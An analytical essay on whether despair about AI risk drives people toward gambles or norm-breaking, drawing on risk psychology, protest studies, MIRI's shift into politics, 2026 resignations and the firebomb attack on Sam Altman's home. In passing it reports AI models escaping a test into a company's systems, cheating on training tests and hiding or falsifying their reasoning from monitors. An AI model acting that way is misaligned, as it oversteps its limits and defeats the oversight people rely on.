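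Surveying only the people who currently work on AI risk would also bias the results, because it would miss those who lost hope and left, making hopelessness look less harmful than it is. Researchers would need to follow the same people for several years, including after they quit, and ask separately about the odds of catastrophe, the value of their own work, and their mood. After sudden bad news, such as the discovery in 2026 that AI agents had been breaking into real companies' systems, researchers would then be able to see which of the three changed first and whether anyone's work changed with it.

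Even that study could miss the effect if it counted only hours worked. A student who gives up on an anagram stops, but a discouraged researcher still has a salary, colleagues and deadlines, so she will probably keep coming to the office. She may switch to an easier problem, or stop noticing when something works, like the dogs that jumped the barrier once and then lay down again. Or she may lose faith only in ordinary methods and put the same energy into more radical ones.

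## Does hopelessness make people take larger risks and break norms?

The mathematics of long shots shows when a gamble is a person's best choice, but people also gamble when it isn't. Psychologists have studied this mostly through choices about money.

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risks. In one of their hypothetical problems, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family at the time, to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, so nearly everyone accepted a larger average loss for a one in five chance of losing nothing.

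Most people became cautious again when a loss was unlikely. In another problem, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. If people think about AI the same way, those who consider catastrophe nearly certain will be drawn to gambles, while those who think it has a 1% chance will want to accept a small, certain loss to avoid the risk.

However, the theory doesn't apply directly to extinction. If survival were all that mattered, there would be only two possible results, and the plan with the higher chance of survival would be better whether a person liked risk or hated it. A taste for risk matters more for things people can lose in part, such as public trust, money or the time left before someone builds AGI. A campaign that is slowly losing support might risk its reputation on a stunt rather than accept the decline.

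Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson showed in 1990 that whether people gamble after a loss also depends on the gamble. Of people told they had just lost $30, only 40% would take an even bet to win or lose $9, but 60% chose a one in three chance of winning $30 over a sure $10. The second gamble seems to have appealed to more people because winning it would erase their loss. So a loss can make people wary of ordinary bets but still open to one that could undo it. An AI risk worker with the same tendency would find a pivotal act, which is supposed to end the danger, more tempting than an inspection scheme that reduces it by a tenth.

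The basic findings about losses have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The findings matched those from 1979 for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker.

People are less reliably drawn to risks that might win back a loss. Alex Imas found in 2016 that people who had lost money took more risk if they hadn't yet paid what they lost, but less once they had paid. A pessimist about AI expects a loss that hasn't happened yet, which is more like the first case. But the people in these experiments knew the exact odds and amounts, and nobody knows either for a plan to stop superintelligence.

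### Hungry birds and overdue rent

Gambling can also be sensible for anyone who needs a minimum amount of something. The biologist David Stephens modeled a small bird in winter that has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. The bird should use a reliable feeding place if it will provide enough food. Otherwise, it should try a place where the food varies, because only an unusually good find can save it.

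Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported in 1980 that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a variable supply of seeds when a steady one wouldn't meet their energy needs. Later results were mixed. In a 1996 review, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals mostly avoided variation in the amount of food but sought variation in how long they had to wait for it, which the risk of starvation doesn't explain. Kacelnik later helped show that pea plants also grow more roots in soil with variable nutrients when the steady alternative is poor. Since plants presumably don't feel despair, taking risks when in need is weak evidence of any particular emotion.

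*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) applies the idea to people. Its model includes a "desperation threshold," the minimum a person needs to avoid serious harm. Suppose a woman needs €1,000 for rent and can have either €400 for sure or a 50% chance of €800. If she has €700, she should take the €400, because it guarantees she can pay the rent. If she has only €500, the sure payment leaves her €100 short, so she should gamble.

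In the model, people near the threshold do best by stealing, even if punishment is severe and likely. Theft is the quickest way out of trouble, and punishment can't make their situation much worse. Nettle explains in *Why does inequality produce high crime and low trust* (Evonomics) that the model treats offenders as people pursuing their goals as well as they can, rather than as disturbed or mistaken. By the same logic, the law could be less of a deterrent to a pessimist about AI. Someone who is sure that everyone will be dead in three years would expect to serve only three years of a 20-year prison sentence.

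Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Most studies in rich countries have found that poorer people take fewer risks with money. But among poor farmers in Madagascar, those who were short of food were more willing to gamble. In three of four groups of herders, the poorest households kept mostly small livestock, which are more productive than camels but less likely to survive a drought.

de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested whether the threshold could explain both patterns. They used monthly surveys of 472 adults, 232 in France and 240 in the UK. Each time, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure payment, which ranged from €100 to €700. Some turned down every gamble, even when the sure payment was only €100. Others accepted at least five of the seven, which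 means they gambled even when the sure payment was worth more on average.

| Responses | Turned down every gamble | Accepted at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to basic costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| The 5% most worried about losing what they had | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Both kinds of extreme response were more common among people who were badly off, although the rise from 6% to 8.4% could be due to chance. A study that reported only averages could therefore miss the gamblers, because a larger number of very cautious people would offset them.

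The model also predicts that as people's resources shrink, they should take fewer risks until they reach the threshold and then take more. De Courson and colleagues found this V-shape when they measured resources by people's own worries, but only in one of two statistical models, and fewer than 4% of responses lay below the turning point. They found no reliable turning point when they measured resources by income relative to costs. When someone's income fell relative to their costs, they tended to take fewer risks.

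The measure that worked better was people's own estimate of how likely they were to become destitute, lose a suitable home or lose a suitable job. This measures expected disaster, so it is closer to P(doom) than a bank balance is. But people who are panicking for some other reason might both overestimate these dangers and gamble more. Even in the most worried group, responses in which people turned down every gamble were about twice as common as those in which they accepted five or more.

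If the model applies to AI, the location of the threshold matters a great deal. Someone who thinks humanity will narrowly survive if nobody does anything stupid has good reason to avoid risks, while someone who thinks it will narrowly fail has good reason to take them. The two may be equally frightened, and a small change in the forecast could move a person from one position to the other.

### Protesters who break the rules

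Gambling with money doesn't break any norms, so the closest research on norm-breaking for a cause comes from studies of protest. Psychologists in this field distinguish between actions that a society's rules allow and those they don't. *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) reports three surveys that tested whether different feelings and beliefs go with each kind.

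The surveys covered 156 Muslim students in India, 466 British Muslims, and 332 students in the German state of Hessen, where there had been protests against tuition fees. The Indian survey was about Muslims' disadvantages and the British one about foreign policy. Participants reported their anger and contempt and their sense of efficacy, which here mostly meant the belief that their group could improve its situation. Each figure in the table is the change in a person's score for an action when the feeling or belief rises by one point and the other factors stay the same. Figures in brackets weren't statistically significant.

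| Group and action | Anger | Contempt | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students, lawful protest | 0.38 | (−0.04) | 0.36 |
| German students, blockades and disruption | 0.23 | (0.11) | (0.12) |
| German students, violence | (0.00) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Indian Muslims, sympathy for violence | (−0.09) | 0.26 | (−0.16) |
| British Muslims, lawful protest | 0.46 | (−0.01) | 0.16 |
| British Muslims, support for attacks on Western forces | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
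| British Muslims, support for attacks on civilians | (0.01) | 0.02 | (−0.01) |

The scales differ between rows, so the signs are more informative than the sizes. Angry people and those who thought their group could succeed were more willing to protest lawfully. Contempt was associated with violence or support for it in all three surveys. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people who are angry with someone still want to repair the relationship, while people who feel contempt have given up on it.

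The link between low efficacy and violence, which is the result most relevant to hopelessness, is weaker. Low efficacy was associated with violence among the German students and with support for attacks on soldiers among the British Muslims, but it had no clear relationship with violence in the Indian survey or with support for attacks on civilians. The German students who were willing to block a highway were, if anything, slightly more confident than the rest. So even if hopelessness encourages violence, it might not encourage nonviolent lawbreaking such as blockading an AI company's office.

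The British survey also measured efficacy differently, with statements such as "I can rely on the government to do the right thing." Someone could reject that statement and still have high hopes for a protest movement. And because each survey took place at a single point in time, the influence might run the other way, since people who already favor violence have a motive to say that nothing else works.

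Some experiments avoid that problem. In a 1990 paper, Stephen Wright and colleagues had students try to join an advantaged group and then told them they had failed. The students favored disruptive group protest only if they believed the group was completely closed to people like them. If it admitted even a few, they preferred to pursue their own case. In a second experiment, students who had nearly qualified tended to protest individually, while those who had fallen far short tended to accept the result. This suggests that even a narrow official route can keep people within the rules, and that hopelessness can lead people to give up as well as rebel. The students had lost very little, though, compared with someone who expects to lose her family.

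Li, Adra and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding non-normative civil resistance under repression*, tested the idea that people break rules because they have nothing to lose. They asked 616 people at a mass protest in Hong Kong in December 2019, and 659 people in Chile in 2020 after months of unrest, what they had actually done. In Hong Kong, 396 people reported at least one rule-breaking action, such as obstructing public transport or vandalizing a business, and 220 had taken only lawful action. In Chile, 276 had broken rules, 240 had taken only lawful action and the rest had done nothing.

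| Average score from 1 to 7 | Hong Kong, rule-breakers | Hong Kong, lawful protesters | Chile, rule-breakers | Chile, lawful protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 4.67 | 4.56 | 5.86 | 5.25 |
| Lawful protest works | 3.93 | 3.84 | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| Rule-breaking works | 5.85 | 5.13 | 5.48 | 4.13 |
| Radical tactics are right and necessary | 6.13 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 3.91 |

Rule-breakers had about as much faith in lawful protest as the others, and in Chile they had more hope. If hopelessness had driven them to break rules, they should have had less of both. They reported more despair in both places, but they also reported stronger emotions in general, which suggests that they were simply more involved. They differed most clearly in thinking that rule-breaking worked and was morally right.

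The surveys are also limited because people may convince themselves that a tactic works after using it, and anyone who had given up completely would have stayed away from the Hong Kong protest. In Hong Kong, people who doubted that lawful protest built solidarity were more willing to break rules in the future, which hints that losing faith in lawful protest matters. Li and colleagues, however, concluded that there was little evidence for the nothing-to-lose idea.

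Tausch later helped test this idea experimentally. In *A fight against all odds?*, Dono, Ayanian and Tausch gave some people in the UK made-up news articles saying that climate protests succeed, and gave others articles saying that they fail. The articles did change people's opinions about whether such protests succeed. But in experiments with 169 and 267 people, the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to break the rules. Their willingness to protest lawfully didn't differ significantly either, though in the smaller experiment the difference was close to significant.

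In the larger experiment, reading about success made participants more confident that their own contribution mattered, and those who were more confident were more willing to take both lawful and rule-breaking action. The nothing-to-lose idea predicts the opposite. However, one news article is a weak substitute for years of disappointment, and most participants weren't activists. The experiments suggest that a single piece of bad news won't radicalize the public, but they provide little evidence about someone who has lost hope after ten years of working on alignment.

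### Why some people give up and others gamble

When a protest movement fails, people may well become more supportive of radical tactics but identify less with the movement. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* reports experiments by Winnifred Louis and colleagues that found both effects. These are average effects, so they don't show whether the people who identified less with the movement were the same ones who wanted more radical tactics.

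Which of the two responses a person has may depend on whether they still see anything that might work. Someone who is hopeless in the strict sense expects a gamble to fail too, but someone who has lost hope only in research papers and polite meetings may see sabotage as the one remaining option. The surveys in Hong Kong and Chile support this explanation, since the rule-breakers had more faith in rule-breaking. Wright's experiments support part of it, because he changed whether students thought the normal route was open. A stronger test would be to change people's faith in lawful and radical methods separately and then observe what they do.

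If this is right, a person who has given up could suddenly start taking large risks when somebody shows her a plan. Tausch and colleagues suggest something similar about militant groups. These groups often present themselves as the only people able to bring change, and they may attract people who consider everyone else on their side too weak.

But people don't support aggression only because they think it works. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who doubted peaceful methods supported aggression more, especially if they also thought aggression was ineffective. Such people may want revenge or to be seen resisting. Advice about success rates would probably have little effect on them.

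The effect of hopelessness also depends on whether things can get worse. In laboratory games where players need a minimum number of points to win money, they generally take fewer risks when they are above the minimum and more when they are below it. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports that players who fell below a threshold were also more likely to steal from one another. The stakes were only a small cash bonus, but the result shows that ordinary, educated people will take from others under some conditions.

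An AI risk worker who expects extinction still has her remaining years, her friends and her reputation to lose, even if she feels that nothing could be worse. A person with a two-year-old child and a forecast of ten more years has more to lose by going to prison than someone who is isolated and miserable. Two people with the same P(doom) could therefore behave very differently, though nobody seems to have tested this among people who fear AI.

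Different unpleasant emotions also affect risk-taking differently. Rajagopal Raghunathan and Michel Pham found in 1999 that sad people tended to prefer high-risk, high-reward gambles and jobs, while anxious people tended to prefer safer ones. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people did the reverse. In Hong Kong, rule-breaking protesters were less afraid of taking part than lawful protesters, averaging 2.65 out of 7 for fear compared with 3.32.

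From these results, we would expect fear of AI to make most people careful. Anger might make them bolder, and contempt might make them readier to hurt someone. The effect of sadness is harder to predict, because a sad person can choose between two gambles on paper with little effort, but a severely depressed person may not have the energy to carry out any plan, however attractive.

Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but no experiment seems to combine them. Such an experiment could test, for example, whether anger still leads to gambling when a person thinks no action will work, or whether having a lot to lose restrains someone who feels contempt. Until someone runs one, the explanations are more useful for making sense of a person's behavior afterwards than for predicting it.

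### Money, questionnaires and people who fear AI

Most people are more reluctant to endanger strangers than to risk their own rent money, so the money experiments may exaggerate how readily they would take a desperate step against AI. But someone who believes she is saving those strangers might feel obliged to take a risk that a selfish gambler would refuse. In Hong Kong and Chile, the people who broke rules were those most convinced that radical tactics were morally right.

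Saying one supports violence is also very different from committing it. Almost all the German students in Tausch and colleagues' survey said they were very unlikely to throw stones or start fires, so the results for violence depend on slight differences among a few people. The Hong Kong and Chile surveys are better because they asked about past actions, though most of those actions were much less serious than attacking a person.

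Surveys of a few hundred people can't rule out that hopelessness makes rare acts of violence more likely. Suppose hopelessness doubles a person's chance of attempting a serious attack, from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. Even if all 466 people in a survey were hopeless, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them was a future attacker. Researchers would see no effect, but among ten million hopeless people there would be 100 extra attacks. Investigators can learn more from the histories of individual attackers, such as the man accused of attacking Altman's home.

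A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that test whether fear of AI makes people support radical action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) addresses the related question of how to persuade the public to demand policies that reduce the risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Attacks would be far more common if concern alone were enough to make people violent.

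Some commentators blame violence on the way people talk about AI. Abrams, in *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence*, argues that an increasingly dangerous narrative about the technology has led to extremist violence, and that public discussion should rest on facts rather than fear. Such talk might lead a few people to violence. But the protest research suggests that a speaker who expresses contempt for AI researchers, or claims that violence would work, is more dangerous than one who gives a high P(doom) and asks for a treaty.

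AI risk workers also differ from the protesters in these studies. Many know people at the companies they fear, and some work there. This may protect against contempt, which psychologists find is more common between people who aren't close. These connections also let them break norms in ways that student protesters can't, such as by exaggerating a test result, leaking a document or misleading an official. None of the protest studies measured lying to one's own allies or to the public, which for most AI risk workers would be a much easier step than violence.

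## What pessimistic AI risk workers and organizations have done

Evidence from students, farmers and protesters only suggests how AI risk workers might behave when the odds look terrible. Some AI risk workers have already chosen publicly how to respond to such odds, and most of those who explained their choice did something lawful and fairly ordinary. Their explanations are the best available evidence of their motives, though people who quit a job or abandon a plan tend to give flattering reasons.

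### MIRI's move into politics

MIRI is one of the most pessimistic AI risk organizations, and it has changed course more often than most. It began in 2000 as an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. He later decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it started an ambitious new research program. By December 2020 Soares was reporting that the program had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan.

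In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If they weren't ready to do that, it wanted them to prepare the laws and technology they would need to shut down dangerous projects later.

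MIRI turned to political work partly because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and because GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. But the public had also reacted better than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their P(doom). MIRI still thought political work was very unlikely to save anyone, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

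This helps explain why Yudkowsky opposed stirring up public fear in 2021 but published an alarming book in 2025. Between those years, he and his colleagues saw how people responded.

An invented example shows why MIRI needed both kinds of news to change its strategy. Suppose humanity could survive through alignment research or politics, and MIRI's work could raise either route's chance of success by a tenth of its current value.

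| Year | Chance through research | Chance through politics | Gain from working on research | Gain from working on politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.3 points | 0.02 points |
| 2022 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| 2023 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points |

In 2022, research looks far worse than before but is still a better choice than politics. Politics becomes the better choice only in 2023, when its prospects improve. The overall outlook is also less bleak in 2023 than in 2022, as MIRI said of its real estimate.

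Hopelessness doesn't explain the move into politics very well, but it may explain more about the two years before it, when MIRI's annual spending fell by 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, the year of Yudkowsky's post on dying with dignity. The drop could be a sign of disengagement, though any organization that ends a big project is likely to spend less. Spending was back to about $7.1 million in 2025, and MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026.

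The 2025 money paid for conventional political work. MIRI published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of his researchers briefed scientific advisers to the United Nations. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. For 2026, MIRI planned to hire more people and to spend less time writing new material and more time helping others reach their own audiences. Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay against unlawful violence also fits this conventional approach.

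A MIRI employee told potential donors that the organization tends to choose projects nobody else is trying, so many fail and a few succeed spectacularly. This strategy is high-variance, but it involves little of the danger people associate with desperate plans. A book that sells poorly wastes some money, and a treaty takes effect only if governments agree to it.

MIRI also tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, even though its president, Nate Soares, has stopped saving for retirement. These choices are consistent because MIRI might need the money for an opportunity in 2027, while Soares doesn't expect to need a pension in 2050.

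One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities and argued that research was still what MIRI did best. This person expected to achieve more over the next few years by influencing AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks than by hoping for major regulation. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would fail at politics and succeed only in discouraging people from technical research. That criticism is hard to dismiss, but nobody has counted how many researchers gave up because of MIRI's pessimism.

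### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. He worked on making the systems more capable, not on reducing AI risk, so his departure did not reduce the number of safety researchers.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He also thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). This reasoning is similar to the argument for a pivotal act. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, a company that trusts itself more than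 its competitors has a reason to build it first, and several companies can believe this at once.

Coxon gave his warning after OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. According to Hall, he told *Wired* that incidents like this had helped spur him to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader. His stated reasons are therefore mostly that he thinks the danger is greater than he used to and that he lost trust in his employers. He didn't cite a belief that nothing could help.

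In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts got 169 million views within five days. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had already been calling for AI safeguards, so Coxon may have affected the bill's timing more than the policy.

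Amodei, Coxon's former boss, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. paddo concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. They may have agreed about how dangerous the technology was, but they could easily have disagreed about what competitors would do if one company stopped, which anyone deciding whether to keep building also has to predict.

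Coxon was still campaigning two months later, when he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon found political activism "kind of cringe" but thought people had no alternative. He considered national campaigns more effective than protests against individual companies. He wanted an international agency to monitor AI chips and make sure no more than 5% of their computing power went to training new models.

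A limit like that would delay AI rather than stop it. Suppose companies now use half of their computing power for training, and their total computing power doubles every year. The limit would cut training to a tenth of its current level, but growth would bring it back to today's level in about three years and four months. Even then, the limit would keep training well below what companies could otherwise do.

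Coxon also wanted people to start "publicly freaking out more," nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice to have the breakdown in private. Coxon thought that warnings from popular figures would increase the pressure on governments. He already had some evidence for this from one of the most widely read warnings in the field's history, yet he told people at the event that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind."

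That remark sounds like the start of hopelessness, but he hadn't stopped. Research on reactance would predict that persistence so soon after a first disappointment. Two months is too short to tell whether he will keep going.

He also advised technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself, and "after that, it's all politics for all of us." Although he had just accused those companies of gambling with people's lives, this advice suggests he didn't think everyone should leave them.

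Coxon also said that people in AI safety circles had privately discussed whether the world would benefit if Anthropic led a coup against the US government. This is one man's account, and discussing whether a coup would be good is very different from planning one. If the account is accurate, some people have taken the reasoning behind pivotal acts much further than forum posts have.

### Earlier resignations

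Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. He told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He then campaigned for employees' right to warn the public about AI risks and founded the AI Futures Project, which later published Plan A.

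Kokotajlo was far more pessimistic than Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, but they also had different jobs. Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance, which he could continue outside OpenAI, while Hubinger studies alignment in a company's own models, which would be much harder to do from outside. Differences in the type of work may explain who leaves at least as well as differences in P(doom) do.

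Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 looks more like a retreat, though his public letter doesn't make clear whether he thought further safety research was futile. Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team, wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises, and that he hoped to study poetry and practice "courageous speech." Leaving safety research for poetry while warning of disaster closely fits the description of hedonic retreat. But he also wrote about how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions, and he listed work at the company that he was proud of. He could have been tired, drawn to a different way of helping, or ready for a change.

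### Employees who want to fix the problem or stop

Most worried employees haven't resigned. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

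Their reasons were mostly technical. Companies train these models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher said many existing safety methods "sort of go out the window" once models are smart enough to trick people.

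This is a loss of confidence in particular methods, which is much narrower than hopelessness. The employees who want a fix still have some hope in research, and those who want to stop must think stopping would help.

People who want to halt training and people who want to keep working on a fix may agree on the odds of success but disagree about politics, even if their argument sounds technical. Suppose everyone thinks researchers have a 30% chance of making the next model safe within a year. An employee who expects a rival to build an equally dangerous model anyway may want to keep working on a fix. A colleague who thinks the rival would also stop, or that a government would make it stop, has a much better reason to halt training.

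Some people proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their best models for internal use. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but it would protect much less against models that escape human control. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

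Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first. Coxon went further at Stanford and said the companies talked about slowing down only to keep their staff from leaving. If he is right, employees who threaten to leave have some influence, but they would lose most of it by leaving, unless many left at once.

A news story's two dozen sources aren't a representative sample of two companies with thousands of employees. People who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, and probably also more hopeful that publicity will make a difference.

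### The charge that the movement made things worse

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who studies industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that people who fear AI have brought about what they wanted to prevent. He thinks they inspired people to build superintelligence by telling everyone it was possible and immensely powerful. Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the organization now called MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI months after signing an open letter on AI safety. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, let AI companies recruit at its conferences.

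He says he expected this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether their warnings might encourage people to build AI faster. By his account, both accepted that this was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits of the warnings would outweigh that risk.

Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. If campaigners convince the United States that AI is too powerful to leave to companies, he thinks it will fund military research rather than stop the technology. He also sees no reason to think a delay would help, because he believes American institutions are getting worse at handling difficult problems. He would rather people improve those institutions in general, which would be useful whenever AGI arrived, or even if it never did.

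He blames urgency for much of this. He argues that people who agree that "Something Must Be Done" but disagree about what to do adopt half-finished plans that relieve their anxiety. Yudkowsky made almost the same complaint in 2021, although the two men disagree completely about how dangerous AI is.

AI companies would have had strong reasons to build powerful AI systems even if nobody had warned about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's group set off the boom in neural networks with an image-recognition system in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Neither group was trying to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. The AI risk movement may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years, which would be serious for people who think each year counts, but less serious than having caused its development.

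The people who founded and funded these companies thought they could build AI more safely than others would, so they weren't hopeless either. The most consequential gambles in this history came largely from confidence. Pessimists who want a treaty could cite that as a reason not to trust well-meaning people who say they should build superintelligence first.

MIRI has a better answer to the prediction about governments than campaigners who only want AI under public control, because its proposed treaty would stop government projects too. Landau-Taylor concedes that Yudkowsky's plan for a long halt would help with the problem if all its premises were true. Yudkowsky wants the halt to last until much smarter people can solve alignment. On wildly optimistic assumptions, Landau-Taylor allows 25 years to invent the technology for enhancing human intelligence and another 25 for the enhanced children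 to grow up. He doubts that governments could enforce a ban for that long. MIRI can reply that a ten-year ban would still be better than none, but it can't claim that a government frightened by its warnings will necessarily choose a ban. Even if a campaigner says clearly that a national race would be as deadly as a commercial one, an official may hear only that the technology is powerful.

### The people nobody counts

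Organizations that publish their plans and employees who resign in public are a small and unusual part of the field. Surveys could reveal more about everyone else, but a search found none that measured hopelessness or burnout among AI risk workers and linked it to what they did next.

The surveys closest to this topic measured what people thought the odds were. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, far below most of the answers from MIRI's own staff. He didn't ask how people felt or whether they planned to leave. In 2024 the company AE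 Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, most of whom doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. They were still working on alignment, so evidently many people can keep going while doubting that their field will succeed.

Neither survey could reach people who had already left. Suppose a field has 1,000 workers, and over three years 120 lose hope, of whom 80 quit and 40 stay. Another 20 people quit because they are alarmed and want to warn the public. A survey of the remaining 900 would find that about 4% had lost hope, although 12% of the original group had.

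News reports would be even more misleading. If half of the 20 alarmed people explained publicly why they left, but only two of the 80 hopeless ones did, reporters would hear about 12 resignations. Ten of those would be from people who still think they can make a difference, even though four out of five people who left had lost hope. Coxon and Kokotajlo are the sort of people reporters would hear about. The engineer who became too depressed to take another stressful job is known only because somebody happened to ask about P(doom) on a forum.

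A researcher could correct for much of this by taking the 2022 staff lists of a dozen safety organizations, finding out where everyone is now, and asking those who left why they did. Some would give the wrong reason or not answer, and people often leave jobs for unrelated reasons, such as a bad manager or a new baby. But the researcher would at least know how many had left, which nobody can learn from resignation letters.

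## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over violence

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff there said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

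The best public evidence of the suspect's motive is an FBI agent's sworn statement. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), police found a three-part document on him that he had apparently written. In the first part, the writer stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also advocated similar crimes and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction," and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

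These are allegations, and Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law. They said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) that they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he had acted to change public policy or coerce officials.

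The two sides also disagree about his state of mind. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness. She saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be," according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution, but that his lawyers weren't seeking it for now.

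The state court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. A search found no report of the outcome of that hearing or of a federal hearing planned for May. The defendant is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him.

It's also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, though the call is weak evidence of that.

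### His links to activist groups

Nothing published so far suggests that Moreno-Gama worked on AI risk. He joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, about two years before the attack. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages in that time. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the organization, took part in no campaigns and attended no events.

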